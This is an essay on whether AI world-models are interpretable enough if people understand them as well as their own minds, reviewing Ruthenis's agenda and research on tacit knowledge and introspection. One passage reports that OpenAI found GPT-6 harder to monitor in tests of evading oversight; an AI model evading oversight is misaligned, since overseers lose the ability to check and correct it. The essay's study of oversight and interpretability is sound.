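# Human Self-Understanding as a Standard for Interpretable AI World-Models

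## The proposed standard and the terms needed to judge it

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what an AI system represents and how it reaches its outputs. It is also the name of the research field that pursues such understanding. Even the builders of current AI systems are mostly in the position of a driver who knows that the headlight switch usually works but has no wiring diagram to explain why the headlights failed. These systems are neural networks, huge collections of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are right, and an engineer can tell very little from the numbers about what the network has learned. Anyone who wants to make these systems easier to understand eventually has to decide how much understanding would be enough.

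Under one proposal, which we can call the human standard, an AI system's world-model is interpretable enough if we understand it as well as we understand our own world-models and have good reason to think that understanding is accurate.

A world-model is the internal representation from which a person or an AI system predicts what is the case and what will happen. Someone who moves a glass away from the edge of a table before the cat comes past is using one. Researchers disagree about nearly everything beyond that. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a world-model as a supposed algorithmic stand-in for the environment that living things experience and act upon, and reports much debate over what a world-model is and how to build, use and evaluate it. Quanta Magazine reports that companies are split too. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a world-model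 will form by itself inside a neural network trained on enough video, simulation and other varied data, whereas Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thinks it will take an entirely new architecture. The same article raises the hope that robust world-models would make AI systems more interpretable. They would do so only if people could read them, and a world-model inside a neural network is no easier to read than the rest of the network.

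### A world-model without an agent

The human standard comes from a plan to get around this difficulty. On 22 September 2025, Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, posted *Research Agenda* on the forum LessWrong. The plan assumes that researchers are not on track to make advanced AI reliably pursue what people want, because too much of the work has to happen in sequence and too few people are competent to do it. Ruthenis proposes to build a world-model with no agent attached in the meantime. This body of knowledge would have no goals of its own, and people would consult it to find a solution.

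Ruthenis wants this world-model to meet four requirements. It should be powerful enough to contain or generate knowledge such as how to raise adult intelligence, upload a mind, or completely decipher neural networks. It should be safe, meaning that it neither sits inside a dangerous superintelligent agent nor gives rise to one. It should have a top-down hierarchical structure, so that a reader who has learned the structure can find specific information quickly. And it should be symbolic, made of discrete, meaningful parts that a reader can understand and combine, like the parts of a program or a textbook. Ruthenis compares the reader's task to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which would take a lot of work but wouldn't require solving a major philosophical problem.

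Small symbolic world-models already exist. *One Life to Learn* (2025) belongs to a line of research that writes them as program code so that people can interpret, edit and verify them. Its simulated runs identified the better strategies in goal-oriented tasks. Ruthenis wants a far larger model, but does not want it learned by symbolic methods, which have a poor record. The search for the right model can use any method, as long as the resulting model is symbolic.

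People disagree about whether a good world-model needs an agent. *General agents need world models* proves that any agent whose performance stays within a set distance of the best possible, across a wide enough range of goals, must encode the information needed to simulate its environment. The proof does not show that a world-model requires an agent, so one might still exist on its own. One commenter on the agenda doubted that this was possible in practice, arguing that a person could learn endlessly many truths about wrinkled shirts, and that only a system that wants something has grounds for choosing what to study. Ruthenis answered that the builders can choose the data, and that a human operator who understands the model well can supply whatever goals the work requires.

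The standard appears in a footnote to *Research Agenda*. Ruthenis grants that human world-models may not be fully symbolic, since people can access parts of them only through intuition and cannot break their concepts down into basic functions or the activity of neurons. Still, Ruthenis considers them "symbolic enough", and holds that an external model would be good enough if it were "as understandable to us as our own world-models" and if "we are confident that this understanding is accurate". This standard is a fallback, since Ruthenis expects a model that people could eventually understand completely, and told another commenter that one could keep asking for explanations of the explanations until only symbols remained. If the human standard failed, that alone would not defeat the agenda, but the agenda would lose its fallback.

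The footnote contains two requirements. The first sets how much understanding is needed by comparison with what people have of themselves. The second concerns accuracy, meaning the grounds for trusting that understanding, however much of it there is. A person can meet either requirement without the other. Someone may explain in detail how a machine works and be wrong, or know only three things about it but have tested all three. Confidence alone is not enough for the plan, since people are often confident and mistaken, so the charitable reading is that the second requirement asks for good reason to be confident. If people's understanding of their own world-models is inaccurate in places, then an understanding of an AI system that was only as good would fail the accuracy requirement in the same places.

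### What people know of their own minds

The better people understand themselves, the more demanding the standard is. Introspection is learning about one's own mental states or processes in a way that outside observers can't. For example, someone silently rehearsing a phone number knows which digit comes next, while a friend watching can only guess. If people could introspect on their whole world-model, the standard would be very demanding.

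Self-opacity is a mind's inability to observe or state much of what produces its own judgements and actions. For example, a person may dislike a new colleague within a minute and never find out why. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone can use but cannot put into words. Most adults can tie a shoelace, but few could explain the movements over the telephone to someone who had never seen it done. This does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong with their knowledge.

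Confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false account of one's own reasons or experience, is more troublesome than tacit knowledge. Suppose a man wanders into the kitchen out of habit. When somebody asks what he is looking for, he says he came for a glass of water, and he believes it. A person who can't explain how to tie a shoelace at least notices the failure, but the man in the kitchen has an answer and doesn't notice anything wrong with it. Tacit knowledge therefore mainly affects how much understanding the comparison asks for, while confabulation mainly affects whether anyone could tell that the understanding was accurate.

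### The argument from the human mind

Ruthenis expects readers to object that advanced world-models are inherently too messy to be readable. Ruthenis replies with an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because an instance of it exists. The instance is the human world-model, which Ruthenis calls "autosymbolic", meaning that the mind that contains it can parse it as a symbolic structure.

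The argument begins with working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Its size strictly limits how much complexity anyone can reason about at once, but people can still reason about the human body, the economy and enormous programs by splitting them into parts. A biologist divides the body into organs, tissues and cells, understands these separately, and then understands the body in terms of them. People also work from the general to the specific. To guess how a geopolitical event will affect an acquaintance at a particular company, one can think first about the economy, then the company, then the acquaintance's job, and ignore every other company. Each step is simple given the steps before it, and each fits into working memory. Ruthenis concludes from this that human world-models are readable from within, and that a powerful world-model can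 therefore be readable.

Ruthenis then argues that if splitting works this well, part of the reason must be that the world itself can be divided into manageable pieces. Researchers on what they call natural abstraction are trying to make this idea precise, and *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), a yearly statement of their work, explains it with a box of gas. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer's knowledge of individual molecules soon becomes useless. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful summaries, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because their usefulness is a fact about the gas. If the rest of the world resembles the gas, a good world-model built by a machine would use many of the same summaries that people use. The update acknowledges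 that much is still missing, including a general account of how such summaries are best represented, what laws connect them, and how they appear inside a trained neural network.

Ruthenis would extract this structure by looking for the shortest description of a large and varied body of data, measuring length in a language that people already read, such as Python. The shortest description repeats nothing, so whatever the parts of a system have in common appears only once, in a description of the whole. If Python turns out to suit the universe badly, the shortest description would include definitions of a better language. Those definitions would add to the length, however, and Ruthenis argues that the shortest set of them would be a chain of simple ones that a reader could follow step by step. A neural network would need a long definition, because somebody would have to specify each of its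 numbers separately.

A commenter on *Research Agenda* identified the plan's weak point. It seems to need a language in which everything that can be compressed can also be understood, and such a language is hard to imagine. Some Python programs are very hard to understand, and a terse one is sometimes harder than a long one. The commenter suggested that perhaps the universe happens to be one where programs that hard to understand won't come up. Ruthenis agreed that some of the hope for the plan rests on that possibility.

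That argument relies heavily on the human example, which supports less than it seems to, because people notice the explanations they can follow. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* used the example of methanol, which freezes at −98°C. Nobody has an intuitive explanation of why it freezes at −98 and not −96, and no textbook has a diagram of it, because the diagram would need an enormous number of arrows running in every direction. Instead, textbooks explain the code of the simulation that yields the number. (Another commenter thought that somebody could write an intuitive account of a rougher fact, such as why the figure is −98 and not −108.) The clear explanations people have are therefore a selected sample. They show that a large part of the world can be divided into pieces small enough for working memory, but not how much of it can't be.

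The premise is also about working memory, whereas the conclusion is about the whole mind. Deliberate reasoning has to pass through working memory, but much prediction may not. *Modeling open-world cognition as on-demand synthesis of probabilistic models* explores the hypothesis that people facing a new situation combine symbolic representations with distributed ones, in which information is spread over many units that have no readable meaning individually. The paper's computer implementation uses a language model to retrieve relevant background knowledge and build a small model of the situation, then reasons with that model using a probabilistic program, which is symbolic. If people think in a similar way, the readable part of their thinking depends throughout on processes they cannot read.

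### The dispute over what people can read in themselves

Another commenter on *Research Agenda* rejected the human example, calling the claim that people can read their own world-models "very false", and gave everyday counterexamples. Cycling, picking things up and touch-typing all draw on knowledge of how the world behaves, yet someone who switches to the weaker hand for a familiar task does badly, which would be odd if the mind could look up what the stronger hand does. Everyone with normal sight can see how a face looks, but learning to paint one takes years. Speakers produce grammatical sentences and catch each other's mistakes long before a teacher explains a rule. Psychologists had been testing this kind of knowledge under controlled conditions for decades before the exchange. The commenter allowed that some people's more abstract ideas might be readable, but thought the claim false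 in the vast majority of domains. The commenter also thought the comparison should be with competent and experienced people in each domain, since the plan is meant to produce something that outperforms humans.

Ruthenis replied that the objector had overlooked how much of their own world-model people already understand. "Cat", "tree" and "grammar" are parts of a world-model, and people can call them up, grasp what they mean and reason with them. Ruthenis conceded that people have to reverse-engineer their own intuitions and instincts, and cannot reduce most of their concepts to basic mathematical operations. But the interpreted part of a modern adult's world-model is vast. It includes everything the person consciously knows, from everyday concepts to the results of science and technology. Anybody who understood a superhuman world-model that well would gain an enormous amount of new knowledge.

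The objector thought science was an unfair example. Researchers can build on one another's thinking only through steps that they can all follow, so the resulting body of knowledge is bound to look readable. The steps inside a single researcher's head often are not readable, and the objector gave the example of "research taste", a scientist's sense of which problems and approaches are worth the time. The objector added that if AI systems also came to build up knowledge through steps they could pass to one another, it would probably be better to build AI systems that explain those steps to people.

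Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a world-model. Ruthenis is right, but almost by definition, if the term covers only what a person consciously knows. If it covers everything a person uses to make predictions, it includes the cyclist's sense of balance and the scientist's taste, and the human mind is an example of a partly readable world-model. The broader meaning is the one that matters for AI safety, because a system acts on all its predictions, including those nobody can read.

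The remaining disagreement is about value. The objector guessed that understanding GPT-10 as well as a person understands their own world-model would be about as useful as having GPT-6. Readability would then mean giving up roughly four generations of progress in OpenAI's GPT series. The objector called this a wild guess with huge uncertainty and offered no calculation. Presumably, the reasoning is that people could extract the part of GPT-10's knowledge that resembles a textbook, but not the part that resembles research taste.

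Both models were hypothetical at the time, but GPT-6 has since been released. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported its release on 3 September 2026 and quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that it might be the model that marks the arrival of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Knowledge as useful as GPT-6, in a form people could read, would be worth having, but it might still fall well short of what Ruthenis wants from the plan, which includes recipes for uploading minds.

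Thomas Larsen, who put $40,000 into the work, wrote under the funding proposal, *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, that the agenda seemed very hard and unlikely to succeed, but was cheap to support and would matter a great deal if it worked. Ruthenis says it could fail mainly because the core idea is wrong or because others build advanced AI by other means before the research is finished.

The human standard does not depend on the plan it came from, because it can be used to judge any AI system's world-model, including one extracted from a neural network. The first question is whether the standard is coherent. People can explain a bus timetable but not how they ride a bicycle, so "as well as we understand our own" may not pick out a definite amount of understanding. The second question is whether the standard is adequate, meaning that if an AI system met it, an overseer would know enough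 to rely on that system safely. An overseer is the person or body responsible for checking what the system does and for stopping or correcting it.

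## Knowledge that people use but cannot state

Decades before the commenter raised cycling against Ruthenis, Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, discussed the same example. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that people can ride a bicycle just as well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. He thought they must still know how to coordinate their muscles, since that is how they stay up, even though they cannot tell anyone what the movements are. He later made the general point in a now famous sentence, "we can know more than we can tell".

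### From the parts to the whole

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person can attend to a thing (focal awareness) or rely on it while attending to something else (subsidiary awareness). Someone exploring with a stick while blindfolded at first feels it jerking against their hand. With practice, they feel the far end of the stick hitting objects. They still feel the jerks, but now use them to notice the objects. In *Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi called clues such as these jerks the proximal term of tacit knowing, and what they lead to the distal term. He argued that people integrate clues in the same way when they see an object or discover a scientific theory. If he was right, the "research taste" that Ruthenis's critic mentioned is another example.

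People also recognise faces this way. Polanyi noted that people can pick out an acquaintance at a glance, yet any description they can give usually fits millions of others. In his day, witnesses could assemble a likeness from a British police file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but this gave the police only one clue among others.

Polanyi held that nobody can rely on a clue and examine it at the same time. A batter who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke, and the word "table" loses its meaning for someone who says it twenty times while listening to the sound. If he was right, a better memory or a larger vocabulary would not remove this limit on introspection. Polanyi also thought that people can take a skill apart and put it back together, and that they often understand it better afterwards. Motion studies, which record how someone moves while performing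 a task, can identify some of the muscular acts. But he considered these studies always incomplete, because a learner who has practised every fragment must still discover the knack of combining them.

He also made a much broader claim, that all understanding is tacit, which is less useful here than the narrower claim about skills and faces. A teacher can define a word by pointing at examples, but the pupil has to work out what the examples have in common, which the teacher was unable to say. On this view, no written account of any mind could be complete, because the reader always has to supply something. That may well be true, but it applies to reading a bus timetable as much as to balancing on a bicycle, so it does not help distinguish a readable world-model from an unreadable one.

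The narrower claim is ambiguous, though. In one experiment that Polanyi cited, the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong syllables when asked. Polanyi correctly took this as laboratory evidence of knowledge that its owner cannot specify. But the experimenters had the list of syllables all along, so they could have told the participants what the participants could not state themselves.

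### Learning a grammar by accident

The psychologist Arthur Reber designed a more elaborate experiment of this kind, which he published in 1967. He generated strings of letters from an artificial grammar, a small set of rules about which letter may follow which, so that he knew exactly what there was to learn. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, give a diagram of a grammar that Reber's group used in several experiments, with the letters M, R, T, V and X. In words, it comes to this:

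- A string begins with M or V.
- After an opening M come any number of Ts, or none, and then a V.
- After an opening V comes an X.
- After an X the string can end. It can also go on with an M and end there, with one or more Rs and perhaps a final M, or with any number of Ts (or none) and then a V.
- After a V that is not the opening letter the string can end. It can also go on with a T and end there, or with RX, after which the rule for X applies again.

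MTTVRX and VXVT follow these rules, while MVRTR breaks them, because the R should lead to an X.

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, describe Reber's experiment with letter strings like these. One group memorised strings that followed a grammar, and another memorised random strings. The first group then had to judge whether new strings fitted the rules. They judged 79% of the 44 test strings correctly, well above chance, but could not report the rules. Reber concluded that people have an unconscious mechanism for working out rules, and called the process implicit learning. It is roughly how children seem to acquire their native language.

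### What the participants had learned

Other psychologists suspected that the participants had learned something cruder and could report it. In *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) had 50 students inspect strings and then judge new ones, marking the part of each new string that made it right or wrong. The rules implied by these marks predicted the students' judgements so well that they left nothing significant for an unconscious grammar to explain. Each student seemed to have their own set of small conscious rules, many only partly correct.

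But a mark can mean several things. Someone who crosses out the T in MVRTR may believe that T is never allowed, that it can't come fourth, or that it can't follow an R. The evidence may also be circular, since a student who has just rejected a string has to cross out something. Perruchet and Pacteau therefore tested one kind of fragment directly, pairs of neighbouring letters. They gave 59 students whole strings to study for ten minutes and gave 30 others a list of the pairs in those strings, such as VX and TT. Students who saw only pairs couldn't learn which letters can begin a string, so the researchers excluded test strings with an illegal first letter. On the rest, the students who had studied pairs got 61% right and those who had studied whole strings got 59%. Nobody could have learned the full grammar from a list of pairs, so scores at this level aren't evidence that anyone has learned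 it.

A further experiment used ungrammatical strings that contained either a forbidden pair of letters or only permitted pairs with one in the wrong place. VRX has a misplaced pair, because VR and RX both occur in grammatical strings but an opening V must be followed by X. Each participant's score was the percentage of ungrammatical strings rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings rejected, so guessing would give zero. Participants scored about 20 on forbidden pairs but only 7 on misplaced ones. People who had studied scrambled strings scored about zero on both, so the score of 7 reflects some knowledge of order, most of which seemed to concern the first pair in the string.

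To find out whether people were conscious of the pairs, Perruchet and Pacteau asked another 58 students to rate how sure they were of having seen each of the 25 possible pairs. They then calculated the score a student would get by rejecting every string that contained a pair he or she had not recognised. This policy would have scored 18.9 on the standard test, which is not significantly different from the 17.2 that actual participants scored.

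Shanks and St. John drew two requirements from such findings for any claim of unconscious learning. Researchers must ask about the knowledge people actually use, because someone who sorts strings by their letter pairs won't be able to state any rules. The test must also be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. An open-ended question at the end of an experiment is a poor test, since people can recognise much that they can't recall. After reviewing several areas of research, including this one, Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established unconscious learning.

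The best evidence for Reber's view comes from experiments that change the symbols between study and test. People who had studied letter strings were slightly better at classifying sequences of musical tones built on the same grammar, with an improvement of about 5% in correct answers. No letter pair occurs in a tune, so they must have learned something more abstract. Shanks and St. John suggest it may have been only simple regularities, such as a rule that the first two symbols always differ, which people might report if asked. A computer model that stores only pairs and triples of letters can also transfer to new symbols, and does so better than the participants did.

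The critics seem to be right about rules, but their evidence doesn't show that people can explain everything they know. Ticking VX as familiar is different from explaining how to sort the strings. In a study by Robert Mathews and colleagues that Shanks and St. John discuss, the experimenters periodically stopped participants during training and asked them to instruct an imaginary partner. People who then sorted strings using only those instructions did worse than the people who had given them. Shanks and St. John attribute this to the difficulty of recalling things without cues. They accept that people often perform better than their verbal reports would suggest, and deny only that this shows the learning was unconscious. For the human standard, this concession matters more than the dispute about consciousness, because other people can use only what a person manages to tell them.

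Some later work has made the reports themselves look less trustworthy. In the two experiments in *Consciousness seeks simplicity*, people learned grammars of letters, faces or body movements, then judged new sequences and rated how aware they were of the knowledge behind each judgement. Repeated items in a sequence raised these ratings, beyond any effect on people's answers or accuracy. The proposed explanation is that people could not see the real basis of their decision and attributed the decision to the most noticeable feature available. That would cast doubt on some of the fragments participants volunteered in earlier studies. It is less of a problem for the experiment with lists of pairs, which did not rely on participants explaining their judgements.

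Other results are mixed. *Learning without awareness revisited and reconsidered* describes a replication with an artificial language in which the choice of determiner, a word like "the" or "this", depended on whether the noun named something living. People who neither reported nor recognised this rule still chose correctly more often than chance in new contexts, but their ratings, and the similarity of the new items to the old ones, were consistent with their relying on a conscious feeling of familiarity. However, Garber and Fiser (2024), in *Structure transfer and consolidation in visual implicit learning*, found that people who were aware of the structure in what they had seen could apply it to new material immediately, whereas people who were unaware of it needed sleep before they showed similar transfer. The evidence for an unconscious grammar therefore remains weak, but there is strong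 evidence that people act on knowledge they don't volunteer, some of which a well-chosen question can elicit.

### A laser that nobody could build from the instructions

Scientists are trained to write down what they did, which makes them a hard test for Polanyi's claim. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs on gas at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970, and descriptions had appeared in print. Collins found no one who had got the laser working from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in touch with people from a laboratory that already had a working one, though such contact did not guarantee success. The electrical lead between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short, for example, but builders who happened to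 keep it short had no reason to mention it, because their laser worked.

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from writing it down. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated because of how people deal with one another. They keep secrets, wrongly assume that the reader already knows, or have never noticed that a detail matters. The laser lead is an example. Once somebody understood its importance, one sentence was enough to pass it on. An author can write down any single item of relational knowledge but cannot foresee every item that a reader with a different background will need, so even an honest, detailed document can leave out something the reader needs to make the laser work.

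Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of the human body and brain, and balancing on a bicycle is the usual example. It can be written down, since physicists have equations for it and engineers have built robots that ride. People can't ride by using the equations because they would fall before they could do the calculations. Collins pointed out that a rider with a vastly faster brain could balance by following instructions, as could an ordinary rider in gravity so weak that the bicycle took minutes to topple. The equations would still help someone who only wants to predict when a cyclist will fall, and they would be more reliable than the cyclist's own account. To turn left, for example, a rider first steers briefly to the right, which tips the bicycle into the turn. When Wilbur Wright, a bicycle maker, asked dozens of riders how they turned left, none got all the facts right at the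 first attempt, and nearly all said that they turned the handlebars to the left.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in that society. Cyclists need some of it to ride in traffic. They have to know whether a driver who has slowed down means to give way, what strangers have agreed when they exchange a glance at a junction, and how all this changes in another city. Collins thought that nobody knows how to write this knowledge down. People can write down parts of it, as in a highway code or a book of etiquette, but using any such rule takes judgement about when it applies, and so does using a further rule about when to apply it.

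This is the most plausible candidate for knowledge that nobody can state, though Collins's reasons do not quite prove it. English grammar also belongs to a society and changes over time, yet linguists have written down a lot of it. Social conventions may be so numerous, and have so many exceptions, that a written account would be endless rather than impossible. Collins also doubted that a machine could become fluent in these conventions without taking part in social life. Language models have since learned a great deal about them from text. But the models store this knowledge as numbers in a neural network, so engineers have copied it without stating it.

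### Experts who could not supply their rules

AI engineers encountered tacit knowledge in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that solved problems using if-then rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford University program for diagnosing serious infections, used several hundred such rules. One rule was that if an organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale of certainty) that it is a streptococcus. Rules like this are symbolic in the sense used here, and a doctor could read them and disagree.

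Engineers who built expert systems assumed that specialists could supply the rules. They interviewed specialists for months, and this became the slowest part of building a system. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck. Specialists gave textbook rules that they did not follow in practice, or said that the answer depended on the case. Engineers often got better results by running the unfinished program on a real case and letting the specialist find the step that had gone wrong. Psychologists who replaced open questions with recognition tests had likewise found that people can react to a specific item more easily than they can produce a general account.

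Many engineers thought the bottleneck arose because specialists had practised their rules for so long that they no longer noticed them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that beginners follow rules, but experts mostly recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones and see what to do. On his account, the engineers were asking for rules that did not exist. Critics of Reber had raised much the same possibility about his participants.

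In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky obtained rules for a program to diagnose soybean diseases in two ways. They interviewed a plant pathologist, and they ran a learning program on several hundred descriptions of diseased plants labeled with the correct diagnosis. On new cases, the pathologist's rules gave the right diagnosis about 72% of the time, and the learned rules about 98%. Both sets were readable, so the pathologist's inability to state a good set of rules had been very little evidence that no good set existed. The learned rules were not necessarily the ones the pathologist used, since many different processes could produce the same diagnoses.

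### What outsiders can recover

English plurals are a clear example of a rule that linguists have written down but most speakers cannot state. Speakers form the plural of "cat" with an *s* sound, the plural of "dog" with a *z* sound, and the plural of "horse" with an extra vowel before the *z*. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of an invented creature called a wug, then a drawing of two, and asked what they were. Most of the children said "wugs", with a *z*. They had never heard the word, so they must have been using general knowledge of how plurals work. The extra vowel comes after hissing sounds such as those at the end of "horse" and "church", *s* comes after other consonants made without the voice, and *z* comes everywhere else. Few adult speakers could state this rule, and the children certainly could not.

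People used the plural rule for most of its history without stating it, although it could have been stated all along. Like the children, Polanyi's cyclists, the people who learned to anticipate a shock and the soybean pathologist all knew things they could not report, but outside observers could find out at least part of what they knew. So when somebody cannot explain what they know, this shows at most that introspection has failed. It would take a further argument to show that nobody could explain it.

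To meet the human standard, knowledge must be stated in a form that a person can follow, not just written down. Every number in a neural network that recognises faces is stored in a file, but no one can learn how to recognise a face by reading it. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) credits language models with capturing what speakers implicitly know about the rules of their language. Even GPT-2, a small model by present standards, can predict how the brain responds to sentences and how much longer people take over a surprising one, but nobody learned a rule of grammar from that success alone. Some knowledge may have too many small parts for any short statement to capture, and recognising a face may be an example. Even the longest reference works on English grammar leave some constructions without an agreed explanation.

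Linguists succeeded by using speakers' judgements as data and mostly ignoring their explanations. When two proposed rules agree about ordinary sentences, a linguist builds an odd sentence about which they disagree and asks speakers whether it sounds right. The artificial grammar studies show how badly things can go wrong without this step. Perruchet and Pacteau worked out that somebody who knew only the permitted pairs and the permitted first letters would correctly classify 49 of the 50 strings on the usual test, all except VRRRM. For years, psychologists had been using a test on which the full grammar and much cruder knowledge gave almost identical answers, so high scores could not show which of them a participant had. Anyone who offered the five rules above as an account of what participants knew would have fitted the scores reasonably well, but would have wrongly expected participants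 to reject VRX as readily as a string with a forbidden pair.

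## How accurately people report the reasons for their choices

Polanyi's cyclists can't fully explain how they ride. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people also give explanations for mental processes they can't observe. Most people who have just recalled their mother's maiden name can't say how they did it, except that it came to them, but they can readily say why they took a job or why they like a friend. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people can observe no more of how they make such choices than of how they retrieve a name, so their answers must come from something other than observing the process.

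### Four identical pairs of stockings

They found their most famous evidence by accident, while trying to influence people's choices with smell. In what they presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The smell had no effect, but people tended to prefer the stockings on the right. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani report in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* that 12% chose the left-most pair, 17% the next, 31% the next and 40% the right-most.

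When the interviewer asked for reasons, people talked about quality, and nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad.

The numbers are weaker evidence against people's self-knowledge than the anecdote suggests. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair, or 26 for the two pairs on the right. In fact, 37 did. Position therefore need not have changed the choices of more than about 11 of the 52 people, and most of those who denied its influence could have been right. Anyone who thought one pair was better made was wrong about the stockings, but not necessarily about their own thinking.

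Other experiments in the series showed similar errors. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the relevant pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. People also blamed things that had no effect. When a power saw was running in the hall during a film, 55% of the viewers said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although their ratings were no lower than those of people who watched without the noise.

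Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, so the error rates they found do not measure how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They also admitted that their own predictions had been no more accurate than the participants' reports, since most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect.

### Reasons as guesses

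According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, using theories about behaviour that they share with the rest of their culture, rather than by consulting a memory of making it. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have only asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the guests weren't people he strongly disliked. Someone explaining why he liked a pair of stockings might mention their fine weave but not their position on the right of the table, because only the weave seems a plausible reason. On this account, people are often right, but only because the usual theory happens to fit the case.

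If so, an outsider who knows the same theories should be able to explain a choice as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. Women read a folder about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor and rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The researchers varied five details, including whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Another group, who never saw the folder, guessed how much each detail would matter from one-line descriptions.

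The researchers calculated correlations between these answers and the real effects. A correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 if one list rises in exact step with the other, 0 if there is no straight-line relation between them, and −1 if one falls in exact step as the other rises. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one list that a straight-line rule based on the other can account for, so a correlation of 0.9 accounts for 81% of the variation and a correlation of 0.5 for only 25%.

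For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. Most people know that good academic credentials make a person seem intelligent. The readers' correlations were only −0.31 for likeability, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the outsiders did about equally badly. The two groups also largely agreed with each other, even where both were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess could be.

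That is a good criterion, but this experiment applied it poorly. Each correlation covered only five details. The researchers also worked with group averages, so a reader who truthfully said that the coffee had not bothered her would count as mistaken if it had bothered most of the others. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

### What to ask, and when

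Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the accuracy of a report depends on where the person gets the information. People can report what they are currently attending to because it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem is mostly reporting what is in short-term memory. Someone who answers later has to retrieve the information from long-term memory, and retrieval may fail. Someone who never attended to the information has nothing to retrieve, so they can only infer an answer.

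Reports made during a task can be extremely accurate. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated their rule on each trial and then put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But this is an easy case, because a person who adopts a rule in words and then applies it must be attending to it, whereas someone who prefers one pair of stockings may never have put a rule into words.

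Ericsson and Simon also noticed that participants in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed were often asked for information they could not have remembered. One experimenter told participants that they had taken more electric shock than average, and asked why. They could not remember the answer, because they had not been comparing themselves with another group while taking the shocks. The stocking question has the same problem, because the preference for the right-hand side appears only in the totals, which no shopper saw. Ericsson and Simon also complained that too much time usually passed before the question. This is less convincing, because according to Nisbett and Wilson, participants in almost all the studies answered immediately, often within seconds.

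Nisbett and Wilson agreed with Ericsson and Simon more than their reputations suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel, what they plan, and some of the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon replied that these are the things their theory says people can report. They also accepted that reports leave things out, especially when practice has made a process automatic, so a person's account of a choice can be entirely true and still omit what influenced it most.

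### Was position the reason?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set four requirements for a test of awareness. Two are Shanks's, from the debate over artificial grammars, and say that the test should cover the information people actually use and be sensitive enough to detect that information. The two new requirements are that the test should come during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards, and that it should not be affected by things like a wish to look sensible.

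Newell and Shanks thought the researchers in the stocking study had asked shoppers about the wrong information. The shoppers generally examined the stockings from left to right. Suppose each shopper compared each pair with the one before and preferred the new pair if it seemed no worse. With four identical pairs, the shopper would end up choosing the right-most one. The shopper would have judged quality throughout and could truthfully say so. Position would have mattered only because it set the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compared this to someone who views one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

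This explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the stockings in this way. It is also incomplete, because a shopper who always followed the rule would have ended up on the right, and 60% did not. The hand a shopper uses may also matter. Nakajima and colleagues describe an experiment in a mock shop in which a blood-pressure cuff on one arm led people to reach with the other. Those using their right hand took 62% of their items from the right-most row, and those using their left hand took 63% from the left-most. They also found a preference for the right in a Japanese cafeteria and in Japanese supermarkets, whereas an earlier American study of supermarkets found a preference for the middle. Psychologists still can't fully explain the influence of position, which they had faulted the shoppers for missing.

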